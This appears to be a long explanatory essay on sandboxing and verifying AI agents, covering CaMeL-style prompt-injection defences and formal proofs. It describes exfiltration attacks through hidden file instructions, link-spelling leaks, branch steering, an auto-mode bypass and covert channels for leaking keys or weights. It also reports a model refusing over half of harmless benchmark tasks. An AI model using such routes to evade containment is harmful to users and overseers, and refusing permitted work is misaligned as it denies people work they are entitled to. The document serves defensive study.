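### The layers of a sandbox

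A program must send a request to the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, to open a file or use the network. The simplest sandboxes make the kernel deny some of these requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a sandbox of this kind for the commands it runs. A command can read files but can change only those in the project folder, and it has no network access by default. The same limits apply to any program the command starts.

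A *container* gives a program its own view of the file system, so that files outside the container don't appear to exist. Claude runs code for claude.ai users in a container on Anthropic's servers, and the container's files disappear after the session. Ordinary containers on one machine share a kernel, so a program that exploits a kernel bug may be able to escape its container. Anthropic uses gVisor, which handles many of the program's requests itself, so fewer reach the real kernel.

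A virtual machine has its own kernel, and the hypervisor keeps it separate from the rest of the computer. The hypervisor protects the computer's owner from whatever is inside the virtual machine, which is the reverse of the aim in confidential computing. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can access only a settings folder and the folder the user chooses to share. The user can make the shared folder read-only, or allow changes but not deletions.

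Most agents also need the internet. A *network allowlist* names the sites that the agent may contact, and a program called a *proxy* checks each connection against it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that an agent needs limits on both files and the network, because an agent with free network access could upload the developer's login keys, and one with free access to files could tamper with the system and give itself network access.

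Finally, the builder can keep passwords and keys out of the sandbox. In the web version of Claude Code, the agent has only a limited credential for a proxy that handles its code submissions. The proxy checks, for example, that the agent is submitting code only to the permitted branch (a separate line of development). It then adds the real credential and forwards the request.

| Layer | What it blocks | What remains exposed |
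|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | Forbidden file changes and connections | The computer's kernel, and any files the agent may still read |
| Container | Access to files and programs outside the container | The shared kernel, or gVisor and the part of the kernel it uses |
| Virtual machine | Direct access to the computer's kernel, files and programs | The hypervisor and any shared folders |
| Network allowlist | Connections to unlisted sites | The proxy, and everything the agent can do on the listed sites |
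| Credentials held outside | Theft of the real password or key | The program that holds the credential, and every action it will perform for the agent |

These layers restrict only what runs inside them. According to Anthropic's documentation, the Claude Code sandbox covers shell commands, while the agent's built-in file tools and its connectors to other software run directly on the user's computer. To restrict those as well, the user has to run all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine.

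### Failures at permitted openings

Anthropic found that the established products, such as gVisor and the hypervisors, had been dependable, but its own network proxy had not. Claude Cowork must be able to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so their address was on the allowlist. A security researcher showed that a malicious file in the shared folder could contain hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because it went to an approved address.

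Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts only the current session's key. The company concluded that putting a site on the list gives an agent permission to use every function on that site.

A narrower rule failed in a similar way. The ordinary Claude chatbot could open only web addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already opened. So it couldn't leak a secret by making up an address that contained the secret. Willison describes how Ayush Paul got around this with a website that had a separate link for each letter of the alphabet. Instructions on the site led Claude to spell out the user's name by following the links one at a time. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the chatbot from following links on the pages it opened.

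A boundary also has to be in force before the first untrusted input arrives, which is a case of Anderson's requirement that the system always invoke the reference monitor. Researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a downloaded project run an attacker's code before the user had answered the question "Do you trust this folder?" The program read the project's settings at startup, and those settings could contain commands.

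### Ambient authority and object capabilities

Inside a sandbox, an agent can usually do anything that its user's account allows there. Security engineers call this *ambient authority*, meaning that a program has rights because of who started it and doesn't have to show which right it is using. *Capability Myths Demolished* (2016), a summary of a 2003 paper, gives the Unix operating system's file permissions as an example. Unix opens any file a program names if the user who started the program is allowed to open it, so a solitaire game can read its player's email.

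The alternative is an *object capability*, a reference that both identifies a thing and gives permission to use it. A program can use only the references it has received from other programs, and it cannot forge new ones. *Objects as secure capabilities* (Duffy, 2015) describes Midori, an experimental Microsoft operating system built on this principle. Each program started with the references it had declared it needed, and the system had no ambient authority.

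Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise Julia's latest message and tell her it has arrived. The message contains hidden instructions to find any password-reset emails, forward them to a stranger and delete Julia's message.

With ambient authority, the assistant can access the whole mailbox. With object capabilities, ordinary software first finds Julia's message and then gives the assistant two references. One lets it read that message, and the other lets it send one reply to Julia.

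| What the hidden text requests | With ambient authority | With object capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Search for password-reset emails | The assistant can do it | It has no reference to the rest of the mailbox |
| Forward them to a stranger | The assistant can do it | Its only sending reference goes to Julia |
| Delete Julia's message | The assistant can do it | Its reference to the message permits only reading |
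| Put a false meeting time in the summary | The assistant can do it | The assistant can do it |

Even if Julia is the attacker, she gains very little, because the assistant has nothing to send her except her own message and the user's request.

The assistant with the full key is a *confused deputy*, a program that an attacker tricks into misusing its rights. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* argues that this danger can be removed only by combining a resource's name with the permission to use it, as a capability does.

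Capabilities never became the normal way to control desktop programs, partly because somebody has to work out what each program needs. An essay on the security blog Unmitigated Risk argues that they "lost on cost, not merit", and that agents make them practical again. But some requests remain difficult. If a user writes "send Bob the document he asked for at our last meeting", nobody can choose the right references without reading the meeting notes, which may contain a prompt injection.

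### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a system designed for requests of this kind. It builds on an idea from *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), in which a *quarantined* model with no tools reads the untrusted text, and a *privileged* model, which plans the work and can call tools, never sees that text.

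In Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, the example is a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL handles it as follows:

1. The privileged model sees the request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program that fetches the last email, asks the quarantined model for Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
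2. An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it where the privileged model cannot see it.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter accepts only text in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter labels the address as coming from the email.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter runs a policy check on the recipient. If the address isn't one the user already trusts, it can refuse or ask the user.

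If the email contains the words "delete all messages", nothing happens, because the program has no step that deletes anything. The order of the steps and the choice of tools, known as the *control flow*, were fixed before any model read the email. Untrusted text can at most determine which of the program's existing branches the interpreter follows.

The email might instead give a false address for Bob. Willison's original design had no defence against this, because the quarantined model could pass the false address to a legitimate step in the plan. CaMeL's labels and policies deal with this problem.

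Each label records where a value came from and who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's policies as small functions that examine a tool call, its inputs and their labels, and allow or deny the call. A value calculated from several others inherits their restrictions. If Ana, Ben and Cara may read one report, and Ben, Cara and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both. A policy can then stop the agent from emailing the summary to Dan, regardless of any instructions in the reports.

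CaMeL's "capabilities" are labels on data rather than object capabilities. The two methods work well together because a fixed program makes it easier to see which references an agent will need.

Debenedetti's team tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, messaging and travel, in which the data the agent reads contains instructions planted by attackers. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives CaMeL's completion rate as 67%, the figure in the first version of the CaMeL paper. The revised version reports 77%, seven percentage points below the 84% for an undefended system.

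### Later designs

Microsoft's FIDES also uses labels and fixed policies, but its planner can react to what it finds instead of writing the whole program in advance. It hides data from the planner only if reading that data would restrict what the planner may do next. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) reports that with suitable policies FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Without the policy checks, every planner tested, including FIDES, allowed practical attacks. With the policies enforced, FIDES completed 16% more tasks than a basic planner using OpenAI's o1 model, because a basic planner that has read one untrusted email can no longer take consequential actions.

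*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) comes closer to object capabilities. Its agent receives, for example, a short summary of an invoice and a reference such as "INV_42", but not the invoice itself. Before the invoice can be sent, a policy program must approve the exact request, including the recipient. A separate program then checks the approval, retrieves the invoice and sends it. Changing the recipient after approval invalidates the approval. With GPT-4o mini on AgentDojo, the system reduced the rate of successful attacks from 31.5% to 0.6%, but the completion rate for ordinary tasks fell from 70.1% to 60.8%.

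CaMeL checks a policy only when the program reaches the relevant step. If a company requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network, CaMeL might investigate an alert for an hour and only then find that the plan never asks for approval. Nikolaou and colleagues' system, CaMeLoT, examines every path through the plan before running it, and sends any path that breaks a rule back to the planning model for repair. It can also check that the plan eventually takes a required action, such as closing every ticket it opens. But it simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

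Other researchers have found gaps in CaMeL. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, show how a secret can escape its label. In a simplified version of their example, the secret is a bank balance, and the variables *a* and *b* both start as true and public:

- If the balance is above $10,000, set *a* to false.
- If *a* is true, set *b* to false.
- If *b* is true, send an email.

When the balance is high, *a* becomes false, so the program skips the line that would change *b*. The email goes out and reveals the balance. CaMeL labels *a* as secret but not *b*, because it labels only the variables that the program changes. The labels can therefore miss a leak, although an attacker can't easily exploit this because the privileged model writes the program before untrusted text can influence it.

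Garby and colleagues also criticise CaMeL for retrying after a failure. Each retry can reveal whether the policy blocked the attempt, which is one bit of information. Fourteen bits are enough to identify a four-digit PIN, because 2¹⁴ is more than 10,000. Their own agent, whose rules for labels rest on machine-checked proofs, resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

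### When one agent gives instructions to another

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, and protecting each agent with CaMeL doesn't protect the group. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then told a messaging agent to send Julie a summary. They planted an instruction in the database to email the information to an outsider as well.

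The first two agents handled the planted text as untrusted data. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction from its user. The messaging agent then sent the summary to Julie and to the outsider. The team's fix, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data separately, so the data never reaches the receiving agent's privileged model.

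The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks that five models completed, when there was no attack, on a version of AgentDojo with several cooperating agents. CaMeL's policy checks were off, so any drop in task completion comes only from fixing the plan in advance.

| Model | Without CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (tasks it did not refuse) | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
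| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Averaged over the five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL.

Stronger models seem to cope better with fixed plans, but the evidence is mixed. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because the benchmark looked like an attack, so its row covers only the other 45. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL reduced its completion rate from 88.4% to 67.9%.

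The security benefit is also smallest where the loss of completed tasks is most tolerable. None of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so in this test multi-CaMeL reduced the number of tasks the model completed by about a quarter, with no measured gain in security. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that attackers who adapt their methods have had some success against every leading model tested in a large public competition.

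### What these designs leave open

All these systems restrict actions, but an agent can also do harm with words. Tallam and Miller give the example of a PDF containing an instruction to forward the file to an outside address. An agent that summarises the PDF may repeat the instruction, and the user may follow it. CaMeL doesn't inspect the final answer. It also can't detect whether the quarantined model has extracted the right meeting time, since a false time in the correct format looks the same as a true one.

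Permitted actions can be harmful too. Ma and Schmid don't claim that every action their policies allow is what the user wanted. An agent permitted to pay suppliers could pay the wrong one, and a policy that checks only whether the recipient is an approved supplier would allow the payment.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking are especially hard to restrict, because a click can do almost anything. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the privileged model wrote plans with branches for whatever might appear on the screen. These plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches for AgentDojo.

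An attacker could not add a step to the plan but could influence which branch the agent took, which the researchers call *branch steering*. They made an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice. The plan was to close such notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's website. Having a second model check each click made the attack harder, but an attacker could fool that model too.

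CaMeL also treats whatever the user types as trusted. During an exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work. One step in the prompt was to read the employee's cloud password file and send the contents to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. CaMeL would have included that step in its plan because it was part of the user's request. A sandbox that hid the password file or blocked the connection would have prevented the leak.

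### The cost in completed tasks

An agent with a fixed plan often fails because it discovers only partway through that it needs another step, which an unrestricted agent could take. Sometimes a restricted agent carries on with the wrong data. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, an agent that couldn't find records for the requested dates returned records for nearby dates, and the fixed program used them without detecting the mismatch.

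The policies also block legitimate work. Garby and colleagues report that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed. For computer use, Foerster and colleagues' system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Restrictions can also make an agent more expensive to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median AgentDojo task.

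*INFUSE* (2026) reported the worst trade-off between security and usefulness when it adapted two of these defences to agents that work through a command line. Progent, which allows each agent only the tool calls its task requires, reduced usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. A control modelled on CaMeL reduced usefulness less but left the attack success rate roughly unchanged. Of the added defences, only a model trained to resist injections measurably improved security. These results apply only to the paper's own adaptations, but they are consistent with a general problem. When a single tool can run any command, rules about tools can do little to restrict an agent without blocking useful work.

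A builder can reduce this drawback by giving the agent a narrower job. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) discusses a paper recommending designs that deliberately prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks. An agent that only files expense claims needs very few permissions, and its users lose nothing if it cannot browse the web.

### Approval prompts

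The usual compromise is to let an agent exceed its limits if the user approves. Claude Code originally asked before every file change, command or network connection. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests, and paid less attention the more requests they received.

A high approval rate might only mean that most requests were harmless. Willison reports that Anthropic later tested this by having 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code and replacing one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They were working on somebody else's project, so they may have been less careful than with their own files, but the result is still poor.

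One remedy is to have the agent ask for approval less often. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes setting limits in advance so that the agent can work freely within them, which the company says reduced approval requests by 84%. The remaining requests would each concern something outside those limits.

Anthropic's other remedy is "auto mode", in which a classifier decides whether to allow each action. It would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, far more than the testers did. In a separate evaluation, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on most Claude Code plans.

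Later that month the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. It tricked Claude into unpacking an archive and running a program that loaded a malicious file from it. In a few runs Claude noticed the problem and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the command. The 720 failed attempts were good evidence about the kinds of attack tested, but this was a different kind. Auto mode is probably better than a tired user, but its judgement is fallible too. Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and no passwords, and Willison agrees.

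Some decisions will still need a person. Tallam and Miller suggest letting an agent read public data freely, asking for a quick confirmation before it uses untrusted data to change the user's own files, and requiring stronger approval for payments, outgoing email and anything irreversible. They have not shown that users would read these requests more carefully. But fixed rules would determine when the agent must ask, so an injected instruction could not make it skip the request.

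## Proving that a boundary holds

Testing can show only that a boundary withstood the attacks people tried, which was Anderson's complaint about tiger teams. A mathematical proof can also cover attacks nobody thought of.

*seL4*, a paper about the operating-system kernel of the same name, illustrates the difference between testing and proof with a program that compares two whole numbers, *x* and *y*. If *x* is smaller, the program divides *x* by *y*. Otherwise it divides *y* by *x*. Running it with 4 and 2, and then with 8 and 16, executes every line without a problem. But if *x* is −1 and *y* is 0, the program divides by zero and crashes. A tester would soon think of this case, but in a large program nobody can be sure of having thought of every such case. Someone trying to prove that the program never divides by zero would get stuck on these inputs.

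*Formal verification* means writing a precise statement of what a program should do, called a *specification*, and proving that the program meets it for every possible input. In a machine-checked proof, software confirms each step.

### What the seL4 proof covers

seL4 is a *microkernel*, which keeps only the functions that need full control of the hardware and leaves the rest to ordinary programs. It has about 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of assembly code. That makes it far smaller than the Honeywell operating system that Anderson found too large to analyse completely.

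In 2009, researchers at the Australian institute NICTA finished proving that seL4's C code always follows its specification. They described the kernel at three levels of detail. At the top level, for example, the kernel may run any program that is ready. The middle level adds a rule for choosing one, based on priorities and turns, and the C code carries out that rule. The team proved that each level *refines* the one above, meaning every step the more detailed version can take matches a step the simpler version allows.

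The proof assumes nothing about the programs that run on the kernel. They may change any memory they can access, in any way, so the proof covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones.

The last stage of the proof found 160 bugs in the C code. Testing, early use and automated analysis had found only 16 of them. Most were simple mistakes, but many could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in. The proof took about 20 person-years, including 9 spent on tools and methods, and was 200,000 lines long.

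The team's proof also rested on the assumption that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the code that starts the kernel were correct. For some processors, the developers no longer need to assume this of the compiler, because they have since checked the compiled program itself. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* still lists the condition that nobody has tampered with the hardware, so the proof would not cover an attack with an interposer.

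The seL4 project reports no case since 2009 in which the verified code failed to meet its specification, but it has found small defects in every category of unverified code, including the startup code. This is the project's own count, but it suggests that attacks are more likely to succeed against the proofs' assumptions than against the verified code. The developers are still extending the proofs. In August 2026, Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on them, completed a proof that the kernel on 64-bit Arm processors stops one program from learning another's information without permission.

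### Treating the model as an arbitrary source of actions

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies this approach to AI agents. It verifies the framework, the ordinary software that receives the model's requests and carries them out, and proves nothing about the model.

The framework accepts only *typed actions*, which are requests of a few fixed kinds, such as reading a file at a given location. The proof treats the model as a *havoc oracle*, meaning that it may return any of these actions at any time. The proof therefore holds whether the model is well trained, malicious or a random number generator.

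Moon and Varshney describe the framework as a *transition system*, which has five parts:

- *S*, the states the framework can be in
- *A*, the actions the model can request
- *E*, the *boundary events*, which are the effects the framework can produce, including "no effect"
- *s*₀, the starting state
- a rule that gives the possible events and next states for each state and action

A policy, Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′), is a condition that each step either satisfies or violates. It can depend on the state before the step (*s*), the action (*a*), the event (*e*) and the state afterwards (*s*′).

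Suppose an agent summarises files in a folder called /work. Its policy lets it read files only in that folder and take at most 50 steps.

| The model requests | The framework's event | Does the step satisfy the policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Read /work/notes.txt | Reads the file | Yes, because the file is in the folder |
| Read /home/ana/passwords.txt | No effect | Yes, because nothing crossed the boundary |
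| Read /work/notes.txt as its 51st step | No effect | Yes, for the same reason |

The model remains free to ask for the passwords. What has to be proved is that the framework never responds by reading them.

The proof compares the framework with a much simpler abstract model of it, for which the policy is easier to prove. Three conditions link the two:

1. They start in matching states.
2. From any pair of matching states, whenever the framework takes a step, the abstract model can take one with the same action and a matching event, and the two end in matching states.
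3. If the abstract model's step satisfies its policy, the framework's matching step satisfies the framework's policy.

The theorem is that if the abstract model satisfies its policy for every possible sequence of actions, and the three conditions hold, then every step *i* of the framework satisfies

Π(*sᵢ*, *aᵢ*, *eᵢ*, *sᵢ₊₁*),

whichever AI model supplies the actions. The first condition makes the two systems match at the start, and the second keeps them matching after each step. Every run of the framework therefore has a parallel run of the abstract model. That run is safe, and the third condition carries its safety back to the framework. Moon and Varshney checked the argument in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

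Suppose the builder adds a fifth kind of action, "run a shell command", and the policy permits it. The model can request the command "cat /home/ana/passwords.txt", which prints the password file. The framework records a permitted event, "ran a command", and the theorem is still true, but it no longer protects the passwords. Banning certain commands would not be enough, because an agent can also write a program and run it, and no method can predict what every possible program will do. Moon and Varshney accept that a general shell reduces their guarantee to whatever the shell allows, so the design's security depends on keeping the list of actions narrow.

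### The test on PocketFlow

Moon and Varshney tested the method on PocketFlow, an open-source agent framework of about 100 lines, with four types of action. The policy limited file reads to the workspace and tool calls to an approved list, and it capped the number of steps.

Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs for two test workflows, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions. In four runs, Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through a workflow. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens. The Dafny compiler then translated the verified code into Python. In tests that mixed permitted and forbidden actions, the Python program recorded only permitted events.

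The speed is encouraging, but PocketFlow is tiny. Moon and Varshney have not yet tried larger frameworks such as LangChain, and a proof for a framework with dozens of action types would need many more cases.

An AI that writes its own specification may write one that is too easy to satisfy. Moon and Varshney therefore hid the framework's code from the model while it wrote the safety condition, so that it couldn't just describe what the code already did. Each specification also had to be valid Dafny code, and the verifier had to reject both a proof with its main content removed and a proof with a deliberate error.

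These gates missed a serious problem. In the document workflow, the safety condition should have limited which documents the agent could open, but the template for such conditions had fields only for file reads, tool calls and steps. When the code was hidden, the model recorded each opened document as a tool call, so the condition "every recorded tool call is on the approved list" restricted the documents as intended.

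For comparison, Moon and Varshney also let the model see the code. The workflow had no such tool calls, so the model left the list empty. Every item on an empty list is approved, so the condition was *vacuous*, meaning it was true whatever the agent opened. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification passed all three gates. Moon and Varshney propose an extra check that each safety condition applies to something that can happen.

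### Effects that go around the interface

The theorem protects the outside world only if every effect the agent can cause passes through the verified interface. Moon and Varshney call this condition *effect exclusivity*. It is the same as Anderson's requirement that a system always invoke its reference monitor, and it is an assumption of the proof.

Coding agents often break this assumption. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that must run tests before committing code (saving a new version of it). A program that checks the agent's tool calls will miss a commit made by a script the agent wrote earlier. A tool with a harmless name can cause the same problem, because an agent that can edit a project's tests and run them with an approved tool can run any code.

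ActPlane enforces rules in the operating system's kernel, where it can observe the programs that an agent starts indirectly. In one benchmark, it resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times as many rule violations as the alternatives, including a version of FIDES, and it slowed agents' work by 1.9%. But the kernel has less information about what an action means. An agent that wrote its own version of Git, the usual program for commits, could evade a rule that names Git, although ActPlane would still detect its network connections.

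Moon and Varshney recommend running the verified framework inside a sandbox to limit the damage from anything that bypasses it. But ordinary sandboxes also depend on unverified software. In April 2026, researchers disclosed Copy Fail, a flaw that for nearly ten years had let users gain extra privileges on Linux.

Moon and Varshney's theorem holds however capable the AI is, but its assumptions may become less safe as models improve, which weakens their argument that the guarantee does not depend on capability. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that AI can now easily find and exploit bugs in most software. A model that cannot get through the verified interface could look for a flaw in the kernel underneath.

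### Policies that do not match what people meant

The policy can be wrong. In the PocketFlow proof, a file can be read if its location starts with the name of the workspace. If the software only compares characters, "/work/../home/ana/passwords.txt" meets this condition because it starts with "/work". But ".." means "go up one folder", so the location leads to Ana's passwords. The framework would have to convert each location to its standard form before checking it, and the proof would not reveal if this step were missing.

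Policies can also go wrong when people revise them. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes an agent with two permissions. The first lets it delete file B once, and the second lets it delete file A once. For each request, the system uses the first permission that fits.

Suppose somebody widens the first permission to cover either file. If the agent deletes A, it uses up the first permission and can no longer delete B, which is a legitimate task. It can still use the second permission to delete A again, for instance if somebody has restored the file, even though deleting A twice is forbidden.

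Agenra checks such changes with proofs in Lean, another language for machine-checked proofs. In a test of 51 revisions that the team wrote, it approved all 21 that kept every legitimate task working and none of the 30 that broke one. But a revision that keeps every task working can still be unsafe. Agenra would approve raising an agent's limit from one email to two, even if the agent should never send the second email. Shivakumar and colleagues also acknowledge that it cannot enforce a rule unless someone has written it.

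Other systems verify the policy code but still rely on a model when they apply it. VeriGuard verifies its policy functions before the agent starts, but *NOMOS* (2026) points out that a language model then supplies the information these functions check. If the model mistakes an outside address for an internal one, a correct function will return the wrong decision.

### Compilers and proof checkers

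A proof about source code also depends on the tools that check the proof and turn the code into a running program. PocketFlow's proof relies on Dafny for both. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (2025) notes that nobody has proved Dafny's verifier or compiler correct, and that errors found in both could undermine Dafny's guarantees. The paper presents verified replacements, but only for part of the language.

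A compiler error, like the back door in Thompson's compiler, leaves no trace in the source code that reviewers read and the verifier accepts, so even verification tools need testing. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes searching for compiler errors by *fuzzing*, or running software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs.

A false proof can result when a function's definition in a proof language differs from its compiled behavior. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in September 2026, presents a very short "proof" of a theorem that took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. The proof language Lean accepted it. The "proof" used a function that extracts part of a text. Given an enormous starting position, the function returned nothing according to its definition in Lean, but the compiled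 version returned the whole text. Together, the two results implied that an empty text was the same as a non-empty one, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction.

The core program that checks Lean proofs was sound. The false proof used an optional feature that accepts results from compiled code, and a standard command lists this as an extra assumption. The Lean team fixed the disagreement within five days.

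### Cheap proofs and weak specifications

AI has greatly weakened critics' long-standing objection that formal verification costs too much. The work on seL4 took 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and few companies could afford to repeat it. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The next month, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used AI agents to prove that the code behind the messaging app Signal has several important security properties.

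EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the Claude proofs cover only crashes, memory errors and similar failures, for inputs under 64 megabytes on a modelled computer. A program proven free of these failures could still send a private file to a stranger.

Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it hardly matters if an AI writes a faulty proof, because the proof checker rejects invalid proofs and the AI can try again. This is a good argument as long as somebody also looks for extra assumptions of the kind that Trail of Bits exploited.

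However, the checker does not test whether a theorem is the right one. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an AI that had to translate the deliberately false statement "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51" into Lean. The correct answer is 45, since adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The AI added the condition that *x* is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false statement became provable, but only vacuously, as with the PocketFlow condition.

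An AI may also describe the wrong program. Researchers asked Claude to specify how etcd, a widely used database, keeps its copies consistent. Claude essentially reproduced a specification from a well-known paper. That specification passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. In the same benchmark, leading models' specifications scored close to 100% for correct syntax and about 46% for matching the real code.

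Tolmach and Klaus conclude that the main difficulty has moved from writing proofs to writing specifications. They work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in saying experts are still necessary, but the examples support their conclusion. *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* adds that experts seem to get much better specifications out of AI than ordinary developers, although AI might reduce the training people need.

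A narrow boundary makes this problem easier because people can read the whole policy. The proofs for Signal are about 6.5 million lines long. Nobody has to read them, but they rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor that people must trust. The three rules for PocketFlow fit in a few lines, though even these need careful reading, as the rule about file locations shows.

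### Lampson's confinement problem

A program can also leak information through actions that break no rule. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, listed ways in which a borrowed program could pass a customer's data to the program's owner. Besides writing the data to a file or sending a message, the program could use less obvious routes:

- It can encode data in the amount on its bill.
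- It can hold a file open to signal a 1 and close it to signal a 0. Another program reads the signal by checking whether it can open the file.
- It can make the computer busy or idle, and another program can measure how fast the machine is running.

The last of these is a *covert channel*, a route that nobody intended for communication. Engineers now also use the term for tricks like the one with the open file.

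The agent that reads files in /work could leak data in a similar way, even if every read satisfies the policy. Suppose the folder contains 16 files, one of which holds a 256-bit encryption key, and another program can observe which file the agent opens. Each choice among 16 files conveys 4 bits, since 2⁴ = 16, so the agent could reveal the key in 64 reads. The limit of 50 steps allows only 200 bits per run, but two runs would be enough.

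Lampson's remedy was to let the customer decide in advance what outsiders would observe, such as the bill or the running time. The system might have to slow the program down or add pointless disk accesses to match. According to Purdue University lecture slides, a 1975 reply by Steven Lipner concluded that closing covert channels seemed to require an unreasonable loss of performance. seL4's proof of confidentiality does not cover timing channels.

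Lampson also suggested an easier alternative, accepting some leakage but limiting its speed. How well this works depends on the size of the secret. One terabyte of model weights, the parameters a developer would want to keep from thieves, is 8 trillion bits. At 1,000 bits a second, it would take about 250 years to leak. A 256-bit key would take about a quarter of a second.

| Total leak rate | One terabyte of model weights | A 256-bit key |
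|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per second | About 250,000 years | About 4 minutes |
| 1,000 bits per second | About 250 years | About a quarter of a second |
| 1 million bits per second | About 3 months | Less than a thousandth of a second |

The limit has to apply to the combined output of all channels. If 1,000 servers each leak a different part of the weights at 1,000 bits a second, a thief who collects the parts has the whole model in about three months.

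Rate limits can therefore protect a large model, but they do little to protect passwords and keys. For a 256-bit key to take a year to leak, the operator would have to limit the agent to revealing one bit every 34 hours in total, and the agent could then hardly do any useful work. It is more practical to keep the key outside the sandbox, as the web version of Claude Code does.

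## Can inability replace trust in a model's dispositions?

A sound boundary prevents some harms no matter what a model does. For those harms, developers might not need to care what their models are disposed to do. Moon and Varshney describe their guarantee as independent of *alignment*, the effort to give AI systems the dispositions their developers want. The case for substituting inability for alignment has two premises and a conclusion:

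1. The harm can happen only if something crosses a certain boundary.
2. The boundary blocks that crossing whatever the model attempts.
3. Therefore the model's dispositions make no difference to this harm.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows, but only for the harm in question. An agent with no connection to the payment system cannot steal money, but may still be able to delete files.

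Moon and Varshney compare their method to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop by gravity if the active controls fail. They consider it suitable for preventing harms such as unauthorised network connections, theft of a model's weights, destruction of files and irreversible payments. The table applies the premises to some of these and to harder cases.

| Harm | Does it have to cross a boundary that software controls? | Can a fixed rule block it? |
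|---|---|---|
| Deleting the only backup | Yes | Yes, if the agent has no way to delete anything |
| Copying a model's weights to an outside server | Yes | Largely, if the rule closes or slows every outgoing channel |
| Paying a stranger | Yes | Yes, with a list of approved recipients |
| Paying an approved supplier for goods that never arrived | Yes | Only if the rule can check reliable delivery records |
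| Giving a patient dangerous advice | No | No, because advice is what the service provides |
| Writing software with a hidden flaw | Not until somebody runs it | Partly, by restricting the computer that runs it |

The argument works well for the first three harms. The two payment rows show that "irreversible payments" is too broad a category, because a rule can easily detect an unknown recipient but not a bad reason for paying a known one.

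### Harm through content

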